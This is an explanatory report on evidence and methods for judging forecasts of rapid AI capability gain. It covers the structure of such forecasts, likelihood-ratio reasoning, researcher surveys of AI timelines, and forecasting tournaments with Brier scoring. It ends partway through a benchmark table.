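# Evidence and methods for assessing forecasts of rapid capability gain in AI

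## What a forecast of rapid capability gain claims, and what counts as evidence for it

A forecast of rapid capability gain, or fast forecast, is a prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) will go from about the level of human experts to far beyond it within months or a few years, much faster than its earlier trend. The usual endpoint is superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters usually expect this rapid gain because they think AI will speed up AI research. In a slow forecast, progress continues steadily or tapers off over decades.

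As of late 2026, the headline forecast dates for advanced AI are more than twenty years apart. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, posted on 10 November by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert on a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders had put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050. The panel's superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, gave 2047.

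Timing may explain some of the difference. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May. On 5 November, after an 11-week investigation, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had made as much progress in one year as would take roughly two years at the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues called METR's assessment the biggest influence on their new forecast. Outsiders can only partly check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

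### Four claims inside one forecast

A forecast of rapid capability gain combines four claims: the trends in AI capability continue, AI takes over AI research, the resulting feedback outweighs diminishing returns, and the process ends in superintelligence. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others. Requiring all four also lowers the forecast's probability. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, arrives at 41% for all four.

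The trend claim is the easiest to track. The AI Futures Project based its first forecasts of automated coding on extrapolating METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) acknowledged that shortages of chips, investment or energy could slow the trend, and that AI's help with research could speed it up. The group's rule of thumb is that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted, which supports extrapolating for a few years but hardly for thirty.

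Even if the trend continues unbroken, automation does not necessarily follow. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an AI that could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon does. Programming is also only part of research. The AI Futures Project separates it from "research taste", the skill of setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results, and counts research as fully automated only when AI has both. Anthropic had not reached that point in October 2026. The Indian Express reported that human researchers still controlled the work and used the models largely as assistants, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

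The feedback claim goes back at least to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The argument gives a reason to think that improvement could continue without human designers, but it does not establish how fast. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a cleverer designer may still take as long or longer to find it, and progress would then be steady or stall. An intelligence explosion, as forecasters now use the term, requires each step to take less time than the one before.

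Opinions differ on whether that would happen. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. The AI Futures Project, which is known for forecasting fast progress, treated the question as open in December 2025. In 38% of its simulations, better research taste alone made each doubling of research speed come faster than the last.

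A survey can ask about automation and acceleration separately. METR (2025) did so in a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. The institute later devoted a full wave of its panel to the feedback mechanism, published as *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Separate questions let respondents say that they expect AI to automate research but expect no explosion to follow, a view they cannot express when asked only for the date of AGI.

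A system that excels at AI research need not excel at law or medicine, so it may not be superintelligent. The AI Futures Project described its own conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. In some of its simulations, superintelligence followed automated research within months, while in others the intelligence explosion stalled until more computing power became available. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that progress may be harder at the top of the human range than at the bottom, because less training data exists there. Superintelligence could also arrive without an intelligence explosion, through ordinary trends and more computing power. In that case, a slow forecast would be right about the pace but might be wrong about most other things.

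### When, how fast, and on what condition

A timeline gives the date at which AI reaches some milestone. Takeoff speed is how quickly capability grows afterwards. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put his median timeline at mid-2032, later than in his group's model, but raised the chance of a short takeoff. He gave a 60% chance of less than three years between fully automated coding and superintelligence. In the group's model, an earlier start tends to go with a faster takeoff. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo was not sure that this is right, since after a late start the first system able to use vast amounts of computing power would already have them available. So an expert who expects AGI in 2050 may still expect an explosion in capability in 2051, and a panel's median date for AGI does not show whether its members expect one.

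A forecaster's most likely year and median year can also differ by several years. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The event can't happen before today but could be delayed for decades, so most timelines have a long tail of later years and a median later than the most likely year. Suppose someone gives 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and 6% to 2031, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median is 2031, and they think there is an 85% chance that the event won't happen in 2027.

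This confusion arose with the best-known fast forecast, *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of the road to superintelligence. Seven months after publication, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander had written much the same at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He reported that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and he suggested that readers might think of the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one. Alexander's forecast for AGI has the same lopsided shape, with 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. An uneventful 2027 would be only mild evidence against such a forecast.

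A forecast may also depend on conditions. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in 2026 there was reason to think that assumption might not hold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. In *AI 2040*, a later scenario that the AI Futures Project offered as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If anything like that happens, the absence of a superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2027 will not refute the November forecast. But a forecaster could also use the condition to excuse a failed forecast, unless they state beforehand how large a pause would count.

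The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Treating the panel's medians as a single person's forecast gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an unconditional median in the later 2050s.

### Which milestone

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from forecasters dating different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked and revised, concluded that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI but not all of it. These are the milestones behind the most often quoted dates.

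| Milestone | What has to be true | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, no slowdown (Lifland and colleagues) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |
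| AGI, panel definition | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050, if before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| AGI, Alexander's definition | AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median 2034 (Astral Codex Ten) |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2047, survey of 2023 (Sarma and colleagues) |
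| Full automation of labour | Machines could fully automate every human occupation | Median 2116, same survey (Sarma and colleagues) |

The forecasts in the last two rows come from one survey of AI researchers, yet they are 69 years apart. An occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks, so probably not all of the gap reflects considered views about the future. Sarma and colleagues noted that framing the question differently can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

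Forecasts also differ because some count adoption as well as ability. Alexander separates the date when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the date when it actually does at least half of them, and gives only a 50% chance that the gap will be shorter than ten years. A forecaster predicting the second date could therefore name a year a decade later than Alexander's first date while agreeing with him about what AI will be able to do.

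Differences in definition explain some of the dispute between 2027 and 2050. A superhuman AI researcher covers a single occupation, whereas the panel's AGI covers all mainly non-physical ones, has to meet a price limit, and counts only once most panellists agree that it exists. Both dates could be right if AI automated its own research in 2027 and the intelligence explosion then fizzled. But TED-AI is close to the panel's AGI, and the forecasts for those two still differ. Lifland and colleagues put the probability of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, while the panel's median expert did not reach 25% for AGI until 2039, even assuming that it comes this century. The newer evidence from METR may account for part of this difference. Sarma and colleagues also observed that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

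### How far an observation should move belief

People who disagree about how likely rapid capability gain is can still agree on how to weigh new evidence. They can use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival hypothesis. Under Bayes' rule, each person multiplies their prior odds by this ratio to get their new odds.

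odds of fast after the observation = odds of fast before it × (probability of the observation if fast ÷ probability of the observation if slow)

If someone gives the fast forecast a 20% probability, the odds are 1 to 4. Suppose they then observe something that had probability 0.6 if the fast forecast is right and 0.3 if the slow one is. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 4. The probability of the fast forecast rises from 20% to 33%, and the slow forecast is still twice as likely.

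An observation that both sides thought equally likely gives neither a reason to change its estimate, however impressive the result is. If a new model breaks every record and both sides had given that a 90% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a 20% probability that the forecast is right stays at 20%. The same is true of disappointments that both sides thought equally likely.

Lifland and colleagues read METR's assessment as implying that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. Under their most aggressive model, from August, the chance of at least that much speed-up by November was below 4%. That low probability isn't enough to tell whether the result favors a fast or a slow forecast, because the likelihood ratio also depends on the probability under the slow one. If the probability had been 4% under the fast forecast and 1% under the slow one, the ratio would be 4, and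 a 20% prior on the fast forecast would rise to 50%. The low probability also suggests that the model itself was flawed, and the group looked for faults in it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, described his updates as minor in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, because the labs had been saying similar things about themselves for months and he had already taken them into account. This reasoning is sound. When two pieces of evidence rest on the same facts, multiplying by the full likelihood ratio for each counts those facts twice. Although he had updated earlier, his estimate in *Quickly, There’s No Time* of the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate after its large update.

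Some kinds of evidence bear more directly on the four claims than others. Surveys of researchers, forecasting panels and opinion polls record beliefs, often about all four claims at once, and are only as reliable as the respondents' knowledge. That is difficult to judge because, as Sarma and colleagues noted, the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration. Grading an old scenario against events tests the forecasters only on the early steps, and they may be less accurate on the later ones. Capability trends bear directly on the trend claim. Measurements of research speed are the most direct evidence on the mechanism, since they can show whether AI is already speeding up the work that produces better AI. Economic models address whether feedback outweighs diminishing returns, but the answer depends on the parameters, and the AI Futures Project admitted that many of its own parameters are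 intuitive guesses. Nobody has direct evidence on superintelligence yet, so forecasters have to extrapolate.

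## Surveys of AI researchers

Polls of AI researchers about human-level machines go back at least to 1972, as Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Many in the field long thought such machines were remote or impossible. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of those voting said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said this would take more than fifty years. Later surveys mostly put the arrival of human-level AI between 2040 and the early 2060s.

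### Who answers, and how the answers become one date

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups to take a survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered. The response rate was 65% among attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 49% among attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 29% among the hundred most-cited AI authors, and 10% among members of the Greek AI association. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2040. The AGI conference attendees, who made up 42% of respondents, also had a median of 2040. The other groups' medians were 2048 or 2050, so the overall figure partly reflects who replied.

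AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began a larger series of surveys in 2016, inviting people who have recently published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reported on the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences, and the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six venues. For the fourth survey, in December 2024, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 people responded, about 10%, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed those they had invited by mistake.

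The two projects define HLMI differently. Müller and Bostrom meant a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts asks about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a much harder standard to meet.

In the AI Impacts surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. The researchers fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then average the curves. The 50% year is when the average curve reaches 50%.

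An average can hide a lot of disagreement. The average forecast in the 2023 survey was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. That figure would be the same whether every respondent said 10% or one in five said 50% and the rest said zero. Respondents' answers did vary widely. The statistical error around the average was smaller in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample, not to greater agreement.

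Neither project accounts well for a firm belief that something will never happen. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can represent a very distant date but not that belief. Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" box but left those answers out of their averages. 4% of respondents ticked it when asked for the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and 17% did when asked the same for a 90% chance.

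### The dates since 2016

These are the years by which the average AI Impacts respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI and of full automation of labour. Grace and colleagues give the figures for the surveys up to 2023, and Portfolio gives those for 2024.

| Fieldwork | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| June to August 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
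| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the newest results in September 2026, but the 2042 date reflects opinion from late 2024. Comparing it with a forecast from November 2026 means comparing people who had seen very different AI systems.

In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected time until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in December 2024, and more than two-thirds of that drop came after the summer of 2022. This differs from the pattern Müller and Bostrom described, in which predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead no matter when people make them. If researchers were simply repeating the same number of years, the expected date would move one year later every year.

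### How much the wording matters

Since occupations are made up of tasks, full automation of labour should arrive at about the same time as HLMI. Yet the average forecast dates for the two have always been at least 56 years apart. Differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigns the questions at random.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may well have made complete automation seem further off.

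A second experiment varied only the form of the question. Half of the respondents in 2023 saw a probability and supplied the number of years, as in "when would you give HLMI a 50% chance?" The other half saw a number of years and supplied the probability, as in "how likely is HLMI within 20 years?" The first group reached a 50% chance after 17 years (2040), and the second after 34 years (2057). The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

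Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they began working in it, and projecting that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years that people gave when asked about HLMI directly, and far below the 93 years for full automation.

Different wordings of the question produced dates of 2040, 2047 and 2116. Someone who had worked out when AI would overtake people would give about the same date under every wording, so gaps this large suggest that most respondents had no date in mind and put one together when asked. This weakens 2047 as evidence against a forecast of 2030, and 2040 as support for a fast forecast. Researchers could easily have given answers this inconsistent whether HLMI was ten years away or forty, so the likelihood ratio between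 those two possibilities is close to 1.

Changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates, because AI Impacts kept the main questions much the same. The dates for HLMI and full automation both moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and again by the end of 2024. Even the question wording that drew later dates gave an HLMI estimate of 34 years in 2023, less than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022. But the full automation date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 while the HLMI date hardly changed, so a single shift in the full automation date means little.

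### What respondents said about an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts asks about takeoff speed separately from the HLMI date. In 2022 and 2023, respondents read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument an "even chance" (41–60%) of being broadly correct.

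Respondents were more cautious about what would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Their median estimate of the chance of dramatically faster technological progress worldwide was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty. For AI vastly better than humans at every profession, the median estimates were 10% and 60%. Grace and colleagues concluded that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility substantial weight.

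Researchers came to expect HLMI much sooner, but their views on how fast takeoff would be barely changed. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median chance of 10% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and 75% within thirty years. The AI Impacts medians were the same in 2016 and 2023 except on one question, where the thirty-year figure rose from 50% to 60%.

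The 10% figure is weak evidence against rapid capability gain because the question covers only the two years after HLMI arrives. By then, machines can already outperform human workers at every task, including surgery and wiring a house. In most forecasts of rapid gain, acceleration begins when AI can do AI research, which may be years earlier. An intelligence explosion could therefore be largely over by the time HLMI arrives, which would be consistent with a low probability of dramatic change in the following two years. The even chance that respondents gave the intelligence explosion argument is better evidence, since that argument starts from automated research. It also shows that respondents as a group rule out little.

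### Nearer milestones

Some of the surveys' forecasts can already be checked, at least roughly. In 2023, respondents estimated when AI could do each of 39 tasks, and the average forecast gave 33 of them at least a 50% chance within ten years. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance by 2028 to AI building a payment-processing website from scratch and to AI fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further for a particular purpose). The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) adds a third task, producing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician.

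Fine-tuning almost certainly came earlier than forecast. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues reported in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, and that AI had found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research. The website was probably feasible by then too, because AI systems were writing most of the code at leading AI companies. Evidence about coding doesn't show whether AI could produce the song, since that depends on what listeners notice.

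AI Impacts counts a milestone task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. That may be well before anyone demonstrates it, so exact dates are hard to give.

Respondents in 2023 expected writing a machine-learning paper to be among the tasks that would take AI longest to achieve. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, tested them and wrote up the results in a paper that reviewers accepted for a workshop at a leading conference. They call it an early proof of concept. Workshops have a lower bar than the conference itself, so this doesn't establish that AI has reached the milestone, but it is more progress than one would expect from the survey.

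This doesn't prove that researchers systematically underestimate AI progress. If forecasts are well calibrated, about half of the tasks should become feasible before their 50% year, so it is normal for a few to do so. Someone would have to grade the forecasts for all 39 tasks to show a pattern. Respondents' revisions also went in both directions, and 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey had later dates in the newer surveys.

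### Wanting a slowdown and expecting an explosion

Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. The figures match those from an online survey of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% wanted slower progress, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace.

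Those answers are about policy and don't show how fast respondents expect AI to improve. One researcher might expect an intelligence explosion in 2028 and welcome it. Another might expect steady progress for thirty years and still want a slowdown, for example because criminals could misuse today's systems. In the same survey, 37.9% chose malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of survey respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Yet 52.4% thought that reaching AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents thought both that a breakthrough was needed and that AGI either existed or would arrive within five years. Respondents who thought AGI needed a breakthrough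 therefore didn't necessarily expect it to take long.

Cybernews also asked about AI that speeds up its own development with little human involvement. Of the respondents, 26.2% said this was already possible, 21.4% expected it within two years and 35% in three to 25 years. Most (69.6%) thought superintelligence would require a breakthrough. Many of these researchers evidently think that AI can improve itself but that current methods are not enough to reach superintelligence.

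These dates look much earlier than those from AI Impacts, but Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a far lower bar than HLMI. Cybernews also ran its survey almost two years later. With only 103 respondents, an answer near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random.

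In December 2024, AI Impacts asked its own respondents which pace of development would make them most optimistic. Thirty-four percent chose a faster pace than the current one, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose a slower one. Opinion may have hardened by October 2026, but the wording and sample changed, so it is impossible to say by how much.

Surveys also give different impressions depending on whether they ask about worry or probability. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and says that the value of the answers does not lie in prediction. Portfolio reports that 3% named existential risk. When AI Impacts asked for the probability of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, 51% of respondents said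 at least 10%. A researcher could consistently give such a catastrophe a probability of at least 10% and still worry more about something more immediate.

Even a factual survey question gives little evidence about the pace of AI progress if it doesn't specify a date. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which 51% of researchers agreed that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, but a researcher could agree whether they expected AGI in 2027 or 2127.

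### Signatories and converts

The best-known researchers often give their opinions in public statements rather than in surveys. A paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that AI is on track to automate most, possibly all, AI research within a few years, and that this could set off an intelligence explosion. They describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and say that productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary threshold. They conclude that governments should prepare for the possibility, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that it will happen.

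A paper's author list doesn't show what share of researchers agree with it, because people who disagree aren't on the list. AI Impacts' mailing list had nearly 20,000 addresses, and 22 prominent people could be found to sign such a paper whether most of the others agreed or hardly any did. The author list does show that some serious researchers believe an intelligence explosion is possible.

Signatories can also know things that the average survey respondent does not. Pachocki and Clark work at companies whose newest systems and internal measurements outsiders rarely see. They also have commercial reasons to present AI as powerful, but their paper recommends reporting duties and limits that would bind their own companies. According to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), the authors also stressed that they were speaking for themselves,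 not their employers.

The same few people tend to appear repeatedly in evidence of what experts think. Three weeks before the paper was published, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki on the dangers of racing ahead and reported that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, was leaving over the same concern. A reader who treats the article and the paper as separate evidence counts Pachocki twice.

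Experts who change their minds seem more persuasive, with some reason. If someone has predicted an imminent intelligence explosion for twenty years, another such prediction provides almost no information, whereas a former sceptic's announcement suggests that something has convinced them. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), whose headline quotes such an admission, reported on 19 November 2026 that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

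Journalists choose which experts' changes of mind to report, and they rarely write about an expert who moves a forecast from 2035 to 2040. Sarma and colleagues note that individual forecasters do sometimes move their forecasts to later dates. A repeated survey avoids this problem by counting changes in both directions. The AI Impacts surveys show that opinion moved towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2024, but they cannot confirm that many experts moved to earlier dates in 2026.

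### Three objections to relying on researchers

A survey that samples authors can still be unrepresentative. Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not respond, and those who think a lot about advanced AI may have been more willing to respond. Grace and colleagues checked for this in the earlier surveys and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Respondents from the four venues added in 2023 also held views similar to those from the original two. These results make a large bias less likely, but respondents can still differ in their opinions about AI from nonrespondents with the same career and background.

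Another selection problem may bias the results in the opposite direction. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it samples. If these researchers expect faster progress because they have seen unreleased systems, the survey's forecast dates are too late. But if they expect it mainly because such companies attract enthusiasts, including more of them would make the results less accurate.

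Researchers also influence one another, read the same papers and follow the same news, so 1,580 answers are much weaker evidence than 1,580 independent judgements would be. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier after a year that included ChatGPT's release and two widely signed open letters about AI risk, and some of that shift may reflect a change of mood. The dates for individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, which is consistent with this explanation, although most of those tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move.

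However, the thousands of researchers who changed their views in response to ChatGPT may all have been right to do so, because it was evidence about what AI could do. But since they shared this influence, their agreement does not amount to thousands of separate confirmations.

The last objection is that building AI and forecasting it are different skills. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents may lack general forecasting ability or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to superforecasters, which is one way to find out how much this matters.

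Fisher and Severini (2025) take the objection further in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that the dispute over whether AGI will transform society depends mostly on general beliefs about technological change, such as whether exponential trends persist and how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. Knowing how to train a neural network does not settle those questions.

This objection is strong when AI researchers are asked when machines will replace surgeons or shop assistants, but weaker when they are asked whether AI can do AI research, because they do that job themselves and can see which parts of it a model already handles. Of the four occupations in the AI Impacts surveys, only AI researcher had an earlier forecast date in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. The dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople were later.

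## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Researchers who answer a survey lose nothing by being wrong, and many of those asked when human-level AI will arrive seem to pick a year on the spot. Tournament organisers try to get more careful answers. They ask questions whose answers an outsider can check later, such as what score the best model will reach on a particular benchmark (a standard set of test problems) by the end of a given year. They offer prizes or rankings for accuracy, let participants revise their forecasts, and score everyone once the results are known. Organisers of standing panels ask the same people new questions every month or so, and sometimes repeat old ones to see who has changed their mind.

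Forecasting questions must be precise, which limits what organisers can ask. Anyone can look up a benchmark score, but there is no simple way to settle whether AI has taken over AI research, which matters far more to forecasts of rapid capability gain.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome across all questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better.

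Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

Suppose Anna gives each of five events an 80% chance and Ben gives each a 60% chance. Each event that happens adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to Anna's total and 0.16 to Ben's, while each that doesn't adds 0.64 to Anna's and 0.36 to Ben's. If four of the five events happen, Anna wins with the lower average, 0.16 against Ben's 0.20. If only three happen, Ben wins with 0.24 against Anna's 0.28. Each gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, so neither can expect to gain by exaggerating.

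A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes a newer version of the score, the Brier Index, on which that forecaster gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. The conversion doesn't change the rankings.

A Brier score can be calculated only once the outcome is known, so a forecast about 2060 can't be scored this way yet. For distant questions, some organisers use reciprocal scoring, in which they reward participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to think carefully, but the scores won't show if the whole group is wrong.

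### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used both methods in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran for four months in 2022. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part, and the organisers asked 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants worked first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

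Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that superforecasters and specialists disagreed more about AI than about any other subject. One question asked when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined judge, answer questions competently across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI specialists' was 2046. Another question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median probability was 1% and the AI specialists' was 9%. The specialists' medians are based on only nine answers to the first question and five to the second.

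Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of debate and incentives to share the best arguments. The spread of superforecasters' predicted dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the AI specialists' spread grew by 35%. Superforecasters may have converged because they found the better arguments, or because they trusted one another more than they trusted the specialists.

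Superforecasters can also be inconsistent. In a follow-up survey without rewards for accuracy, their median estimate of the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.75% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. The chance by 2100 cannot be lower, since that period includes every year up to 2070.

By the time the institute scored the first forecasts, 38 questions had resolved. AI had done much better than either group expected. These are the probabilities each group had given to what happened.

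| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the two Olympiad figures have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where the worst possible score is 1. The domain experts did better in all four rows, by factors of between two and four. The same advances in language models lie behind all four results, so they are far from independent and are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the factors would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because it treats the results as independent.

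Forecasters in an earlier, separate contest had also underestimated AI progress. *AI Forecasting* (2023) reports that in the contest's first year, scores on MATH and MMLU fell far into the upper tail of participants' forecasts.

XPT participants underestimated progress in some technologies but overestimated it in carbon removal. Superforecasters predicted that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and domain experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's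 forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed an AI Digest survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Respondents who expected fast progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. Most respondents were early in their careers, and the AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its own newsletter and social media. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, much earlier than AI researchers in general expect it.

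| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
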